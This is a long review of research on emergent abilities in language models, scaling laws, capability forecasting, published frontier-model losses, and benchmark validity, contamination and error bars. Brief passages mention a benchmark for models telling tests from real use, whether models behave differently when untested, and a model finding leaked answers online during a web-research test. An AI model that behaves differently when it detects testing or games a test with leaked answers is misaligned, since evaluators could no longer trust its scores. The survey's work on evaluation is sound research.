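Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined when abilities appear during training. They used ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to complete a repeat of a string from earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but every run at 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds at any given size.

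The ability depends on attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. Each head has its own pattern for drawing information from earlier positions. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described a type called the induction head. Suppose a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again. One head records at "Smith" that the previous token was "Mary". At the second "Mary", the induction head finds that record and copies "Smith" as the prediction. Neither head helps much with this task without the other. Baherwani and colleagues report that Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form at the same time as a model's use of its context sharply improves.

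In the Pythia runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next, so the jump appears even with a continuous metric. It may be less sudden than it looks, because for most of training the copies are 1,000 updates, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. Each result also concerns a single prompt, and different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise less steeply.

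To test what caused a jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the copy of the model saved just after it and inserted them into the copy saved just before. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. They repeated the experiment with other simple tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. The results are direct evidence of what changed inside the network for these tasks. The models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and nobody has shown that more complex abilities arise in the same way.

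Further experiments suggest why learning can be abrupt. The researchers trained transformers on artificial sequences in which each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in an earlier part of the sequence. With short sequences, the loss fell smoothly. With longer ones, it stayed flat for a long time before dropping suddenly, and with the longest, the model made no progress in 10,000 updates. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right cells, the flat period shrank to about 100 updates at every length. The hard part was finding the right cells, and the loss hardly improved until a head had roughly found them.

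In grokking, a network masters its training examples while still guessing on new ones, and starts to get the new ones right only much later. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The training loss is already low when the test score jumps, whereas in the abrupt learning that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the training loss itself drops. Later measurements inside grokking networks showed that the useful mechanism develops gradually while the test score stays flat, according to the literature review in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. Grokking experiments involve many passes over a small set of examples, which makes them a doubtful guide to pretraining, where a model sees most text only once or a few times.

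In the same paper's own experiment, from November 2025, word length and vocabulary changed abruptly together. A transformer with 3.6 million parameters learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and the change came early in training, when its output turned from fragments into recognisable words. The loss curves showed no such transition. The scoring may also explain part of the abruptness, because one of the measures, the number of correct words, counts a word only if every character is right. This explanation applies less well to average word length.

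### Making the claim testable

Experiments like these can establish that a change was sudden, but the 2022 definition also required that the change be unpredictable. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that people often make together. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law of compute. An experiment could refute it, for instance by showing that loss stops falling as compute grows. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly appear as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no experiment could refute the strong hypothesis, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. If an ability fails to appear, a supporter can always reply that the models are still too small.

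The argument succeeds against the general claim, but a claim about a particular ability can be tested. For example, the prediction "Models in this family will begin to solve these programming problems at about 300 billion parameters" could turn out to be false. The claim that nobody can predict a particular ability is also testable, since one successful forecast would refute it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore ask researchers to name abilities and scales beforehand and to preregister (publish in advance) their hypotheses, metrics and analyses. They also want a reason to think that each test measures a real ability in a language model, since most of these tests are copies of tests designed for humans.

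### Why task scores are hard to extrapolate

The simplest forecast fits a curve to the scores of small models and extends it, as researchers do with loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often this could work on 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. They looked for a smooth, predictable relation between task score and loss, one that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) had one. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

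The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, changed direction as loss fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved smoothly in data from another group, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The 39% figure therefore describes one set of models and tests under current practice, not a fixed property of the tasks. Lourie and colleagues note in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments that better metrics make some, but not all, of these trends more regular.

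The three researchers who had blamed scoring rules for apparent jumps later worked with others to study why multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five model families on twelve benchmarks, question by question. They first measured the probability that a model gives to the right answer among everything it could write. On a set of school science questions, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Scoring then divides this probability by the total probability of all the listed options, and after that step the correlation was as high for only about 40% of the questions. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered that percentage again.

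Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them has 0.5, it answers wrongly. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of every wrong option separately for each question, because changes in these probabilities don't cancel out when averaged across questions. Larger models tend to give more probability to both right and wrong options, but for the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can differ by several orders of magnitude. The Brier score is continuous, but it also depends on the wrong options, so it did not restore the lost predictability. This is evidence against the idea that a smooth metric alone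 would make abilities predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why forecasting is difficult but do not make a forecast.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether models that still guess on a task contain any sign of when larger ones will succeed. They trained such models further on examples of the task, a step called fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved this point further towards weak models. The researchers described the score as

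score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises once L falls below the threshold E. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

with k, α and C as fitted constants. To forecast what happens without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples in a prompt.

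They fitted these formulas to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, and checked the forecasts on versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. By this standard, they could predict the threshold on MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, 2.3 for CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

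These leads are short compared with the permitted error. Under the 2020 compute law, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times as much compute, so a forecast could miss by nearly its whole lead and still count as a success. When Snell and colleagues used all the copies of the smaller model, though, the errors were often well below the limit.

They also predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to succeed on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and solved only 0.16% of the problems. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for this kind of specific claim, but nobody can check it because no larger Llama 2 model exists.

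*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used 77 released models from 21 families instead of training new ones. Compute predicts ability poorly across families, because some get much more ability from the same compute than others. The researchers therefore combined each model's results on eight standard benchmarks into three summary scores, which captured about 97% of the variation. Within a family, the main summary score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then used an S-shaped curve to relate the summary scores to performance on the task of interest.

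Ruan and colleagues generally fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included word unscrambling, three-digit subtraction and two other supposedly emergent abilities. With so many models on the graph, the jumps became smooth but steep curves. The forecasts predicted the rise accurately, with much smaller errors than forecasts based on training compute. They had also preregistered their formulas in May 2024, and that September they checked them against 20 newer models, including a Llama 3.1 model trained with over 400 times the compute of that Llama 2 model. The forecasts held up well.

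However, the formula requires the new model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, so it can predict that a model will be able to unscramble words only after someone has trained and tested that model. To forecast earlier, a developer must first predict the benchmark scores from compute within one model family, which adds another source of error.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt with the problem that small models score near zero on hard benchmarks and so leave no trend to extend. They gave the models adjustable amounts of help. They revealed the first part of a worked solution, or showed all of it with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that scored near zero without it. Apart from an adjustable floor and ceiling, their formula is

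accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where σ is the S-shaped function, C is the logarithm (base 10) of compute, H is the amount of help, and the β's are fitted constants. Help and compute are interchangeable at a fixed rate. If β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 2, for example, raising H by 0.5 would do as much as ten times the compute. The researchers fit the formula to small models at every level of help and then calculate the accuracy of a large model with H set to zero.

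Their best test used Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe. They forecast the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ operations of compute, using models trained with up to 10²⁰ and a stronger model to provide the help. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true figure, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² operations improved it by only one point. Across all the model families and benchmarks they examined, the median error of their forecasts was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves.

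This is a much longer lead than Snell and colleagues achieved, and it applies to the all-or-nothing score that users care about. But the researchers already had the large model's result when they tested the method, and Delphi was the only one of their five model families designed for scaling studies. The main comparison left out cases where every model in a family scored zero, so it could not show whether the method predicts abilities that then fail to appear. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model, which may not exist for abilities beyond those of today's best models.

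The accuracy of the Delphi forecasts also depended on repeated training. When van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the results of three seeds at every compute budget below the largest, their forecasts from different sets of small models missed by an average of 3.3 points. With only the original seed at each budget, they missed by an average of 10.2 points.

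## What the loss and capability records of frontier models show

Until late 2026, outsiders could see how frontier models scored on tests but not how well their base models predicted text. Then OpenAI and Anthropic published losses for many of their models. These records extend the loss trend to the strongest models. Some of the models have nearly the same loss but very different abilities, because much of the progress since 2024 came from training and reasoning after pretraining.

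### OpenAI's losses

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measures these losses on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training text. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A Chinese news report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not yet released in November 2026. The geometric mean probability of the correct token therefore rose from e^−0.99, or 37%, for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

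Pachocki matches these loss numbers with abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought. Below a loss of 0.8, models gained what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and it began to get major results one after another when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

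He also lists several weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different test sets and training mixtures, so their losses are hard to compare. Nobody cares about predicting code for its own sake. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not reduce its loss. Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach on this code. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.3, the same drop removed only about a quarter.

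The choice of code as the test text also matters. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, their skill at predicting code is weak evidence of their general ability. A later model's loss on this test could likewise fall partly because its training text contained more code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the training text among the things developers still adjust to improve pretraining.

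### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

To compare loss with ability over several years, researchers need a measure of ability that stays useful for that long. Single benchmarks don't, because models reach the top score within months or a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, on one numerical scale. Researchers can then compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

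The idea resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index of this kind:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the S-shaped function, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that a is always 1 and that the questions on an old test have difficulty 0. A model that gets 73% on the old test has an ability of 1. If it gets 12% on a new test, that test has a difficulty of 3. A second model that gets 50% on the new test has an ability of 3, and a third that gets 27% on the old test has an ability of −1. The second and third models can be compared, even though they took no test in common, because the first model took both tests.

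Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so the scale needs fixed points. The research group Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Differences in the index reflect differences in the odds of success on these benchmarks, and two models that each gain ten points have not necessarily become more useful by the same amount.

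### The same loss with different ability

Jared Kaplan, the first-named researcher on the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to using it alone to limit development. He compared losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reports them, next to Epoch AI's public ECI scores and 90% ranges.

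| Model | Base-model loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

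Losses are not comparable between the two companies, but within each company, AECI scores clearly do not track loss. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly moved while the AECI rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The public scores support this difference, since the ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 are far apart. The step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is less certain, because the public range for 3.6 includes 130.

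The two indices agree well for these models but not for newer ones. Claude Fable 5 has an AECI of 169.9 and a public ECI of 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8). Anthropic also tests its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their publicly available configuration, so the AECI is a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

In Du and colleagues' experiments, base models with equal loss had roughly equal scores regardless of size. The frontier record is consistent with this, but shows that the relation breaks down when models differ in what happens after pretraining.

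### Why reasoning does not lower the loss

The published losses describe base models, before reinforcement learning, so they do not reflect later training. They also exclude any benefit from reasoning, because the model must give a probability for each next token of a fixed text after one pass through the network. When a model writes a chain of thought, each new token brings another pass, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. An answer that follows 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore uses roughly 10,000 times as much computation as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning increases the frequency of the kinds of reasoning that lead to high-scoring answers.

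Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison than commercial models because some pairs share a base model and so have the same pretraining loss. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3's base model. In Epoch AI's table, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B in July 2025. The one that answers directly scores 139.0, and the one that reasons first scores 144.8. In both pairs, the 90% ranges do not overlap. These gains of about six points combine the effects of different post-training and longer reasoning, so they don't show how much each contributed.

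Spending still more computation on each answer has brought smaller gains on this index. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its reasoning models that use this extra computation. For o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the Pro version scores between 0.3 and 3 points higher than the ordinary one, and the ranges overlap each time. The gains were larger for the more recent models. An index of benchmark scores may understate the value of extra computation on problems where a correct answer is rare but easy to check. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of solving it at least once in 50 attempts.

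These comparisons don't establish a scaling law for reinforcement learning, because that would require training one base model with many different amounts of it, and the release record has only one or two points per base model. They do indicate that a forecast of ability from pretraining loss alone can be wrong by more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures ability in units of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Human experts first do each task, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time, which one can write as

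P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for the task and β is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts the horizon of o3 at around 110 minutes. This is how long the tasks take people, not how long o3 worked, and o3 would fail about half of the tasks of that length. If β were 0.6, an agent with this horizon would succeed on 65% of 55-minute tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only 22 minutes. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. It attributes the increase mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and stronger reasoning and tool use.

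### Faster progress since 2024

Progress has accelerated as measured by both the ECI and the time horizon. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

To test whether this pattern was visible only in hindsight, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and tested them on later models. On three of four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index), progress was clearly faster than a single straight line would predict. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best across the three. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, a single straight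 line fitted best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and its record begins only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in other areas. Its evidence also cannot isolate the cause, because reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater use of computation at run time all arrived within a few months. The date of the acceleration is uncertain too. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that ECI growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October.

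METR's more recent *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

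### The sudden drop in loss in 2026

Loss and ability changed pace at different times. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls more in nine months than it did in the three years before February 2026.

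Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing the research. A LessWrong user gives a more ordinary version of this explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). According to the user, OpenAI failed to scale pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months.

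Anthropic's record supports this explanation. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November 2026 an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a rate of about 0.043 a year. The rate roughly doubled rather than rising sevenfold, even though counting an unreleased model raises the second figure. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure loss on different text, but it suggests that much of OpenAI's sharp bend came from the company catching up with its own plans, on top of a milder acceleration at both companies.

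Changes in measurement may also have distorted OpenAI's curve. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays a concern that the curve is not corrected for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01 even when the model predicts the code equally well. Without a correction, this would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could not explain a drop two years later. Mowshowitz also notes that the test set is small. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, but doubts this himself.

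Microsoft has published one result that avoids the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer. The model got 0.819, close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman proposes using bits per byte for comparisons between companies with different tokenizers.

### Whether lower loss caused the new abilities

Pachocki describes the new abilities as emerging from progress on loss. Some of the record supports him. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its AECI ten points higher. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 were post-trained as part of the same group of models, and Fable 5.2 has the lower loss (0.237 against 0.243) and the higher AECI (179.4 against 177.4). Neither comparison is controlled. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o, so its post-training had probably improved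 as well, and the two-point difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 is within the usual uncertainty of such an index.

The link between particular losses and particular abilities is much weaker. OpenAI's graph has 13 released models, and only the last few are below 0.8. These are also the newest models, with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that a correlation is easy to find when everything is improving over time, and that it doesn't show that the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously. According to 机器之心, METR also found no acceleration in the ECI in 2026 comparable to the one in loss. That counts against the ECI rising by a fixed amount for a given drop in loss, although a curved relation could still hold, especially near the loss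 floor.

Pachocki chose the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.76 after the abilities had appeared. His one forecast is that further transformative abilities will arrive when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he does not know what they will be. By Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's standard, a testable claim must name both a scale and an ability, and Pachocki names only the scale.

Developers could run a better test with models they already have. They could give base models with different losses the same post-training and the same amount of reasoning, then publish the scores. The closest result to this is one that 机器之心 reports from the exchange between the companies. OpenAI found that as loss fell, its models could do more tasks without writing any chain of thought. Longer written reasoning cannot explain that improvement, but better post-training might.

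### Whether scaling has stalled

In late 2024 many observers thought that pretraining had reached its limits. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collects the evidence. Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed by the results of large training runs. Anthropic had promised a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and then stopped mentioning it. The research firm SemiAnalysis replied that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed as expected, and that Anthropic had used it to produce training data for the smaller Sonnet instead of selling it. Cost made this plausible, since Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the lack of a release was poor evidence that the model had failed.

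The loss records show that the pause was real but temporary. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and Anthropic's stayed at 0.279 for three releases. In 2026 both fell well below their earlier values. Raschka reads OpenAI's graph as confirming that pretraining never plateaued and only attracted less attention than reinforcement learning.

This does not refute every sceptic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Anthropic's account of its own progress partly fits that description. Sam McCandlish, another of the researchers behind the 2020 laws, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the strongest,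 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, although research on those algorithms also uses a lot of compute.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, claims that scaling language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. Critics who share this view point out that people learn from far less experience than models do. A falling loss does not answer this objection, because loss does not measure how much a model learns from each example. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

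The published curves plot loss against dates, so they cannot show how much of the drop came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. The drop would be mostly due to better methods if loss at a given amount of compute had fallen sharply, and due to scale if the new models lay further along the old curve.

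## What a test score can and cannot show

Capability indices and most claims about emergence are based on benchmark scores. Suppose a model gets 80% on a test of mathematical reasoning. Anyone who concludes that it reasons well assumes that the questions require reasoning, that the model had not seen them before, and that the prompt and the marking were fair. They also assume that the score was not luck and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Researchers have found problems with all these assumptions.

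### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of the ability they tested, but nearly half of these definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For 12%, the designers took all their questions from datasets that were easy to get.

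The choice of questions can limit what a score means. AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score does not predict how well a model will do with larger numbers. GSM8K requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a test of solving school mathematics problems, but want more justification for using it as a test of logical reasoning.

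The review's percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and may miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Researchers can check a test's validity by comparing it with other tests. Its scores should correlate strongly with scores on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 benchmarks. The second check is hard for language model benchmarks to pass, because Ruan and colleagues found that models' scores on very different tests tend to rise together.

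### Competence and performance

Competence is what a model can do under suitable conditions, and performance is what it does on a particular test. A model may fail a test because the prompt did not bring out an ability it has, or pass by using a shortcut without having the ability.

Even the layout of a prompt can affect a model's score. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) varied the formatting of prompts with solved examples while keeping their meaning the same. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 differed by 76 percentage points between formats. The models tested are now old, but newer ones still respond differently to different prompts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Questions that earlier researchers had chosen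 for GPT-4.1 worked well on some newer models but understated the ability of others.

Several controls help to show whether a failure reflects a lack of ability:

- Testers can try many prompts and report the range of scores, or choose the best prompt for each model on a separate set of questions.
- They can test the required answer format on its own and allow retries. About 21% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require structured output, which can itself be difficult for a model.
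- They can give the model many attempts. If it occasionally succeeds, the task is possible for it but unlikely to go well.
- They can fine-tune the model on similar tasks, as Snell and colleagues did.

Refusals need separate treatment. On tests of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success to get a cautious upper bound on the model's ability, according to a passage quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*.

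To find out whether a model succeeded by using a shortcut, testers change the question so that the shortcut no longer works but a model with the ability should still succeed. They can reorder the answer options, or alter mathematics problems to test reasoning. They can also hide the question and see whether the model still picks the right option, which would suggest a shortcut. Failures are harder to interpret, because testers can never rule out that a better prompt would have worked.

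### Contamination

The best-known shortcut is memorizing the test itself. Developers look for this contamination by searching the training text for passages that match test questions. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open model, the developers searched for shared sequences of eight tokens, extended each match, and removed documents that overlapped heavily with a question. They acknowledge that this misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders without the training text can check whether a model gives suspiciously high probabilities to the test questions or reproduces a "canary", a unique string that the test's designers planted in the test files.

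Another method compares scores on the original questions with scores on reworded versions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this on versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions gave them an average advantage of 18.7 percentage points on the original wording. Models trained only on the legitimate practice questions had no such advantage. The calculation has to allow for the effect of rewording, which lowered even clean models' scores on one benchmark by about 21 points. The method also missed models that had trained on the reworded questions, although a comparison with newly written questions did detect them.

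Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models on the original questions and again on the reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. By contrast, one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K. These results are good evidence that contamination had not distorted the order of the 47 models, which are from the Llama 3 generation or earlier. They do not show how much contamination had raised all the models' scores together, because the method compares models with one another or with a reference model that may itself be contaminated.

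In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies, or about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to near the maximum. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Loss was more sensitive than the scores, as a single copy brought almost every model's loss on the test below the estimated minimum for training on clean text.

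*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found that gains from leaked facts can persist when a test is reworded. Each of the 2,048 tasks offered four possible values, and only a private fact determined which was right. Singh trained two versions of each model and showed each version a different half of the facts. Accuracy on the exposed tasks was 3.2 to 10.7 points higher, and 3.2 to 10.3 points higher when Singh paraphrased them. The two studies' results probably differ because Singh's models only had to recall one value and choose it from a list, while the small models in the MATH study had to recall and write a whole solution. Rewording a test is therefore a useful control, but it can fail to detect leaked facts that still reveal the answer.

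A model that can search the web may also find answers during the test. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a multi-agent setup on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found that 11 of its solutions were unintended. After the company blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### Error bars

A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible ones. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

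√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the width of this interval would take four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's correction treats related questions as a cluster. It raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which repeats each math question in several languages.

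Researchers who compare two models can get a more precise result by using the same questions for both. Suppose model A scores 84% and model B 80% on the same 200 questions. If researchers treat the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(2.6² + 2.8²) = 3.8 points, so A's lead could easily be luck. But they can also count the questions on which only one model was right:

| Only A right | Only B right | A's lead | Standard error of the lead |
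|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 points | 1.7 points |
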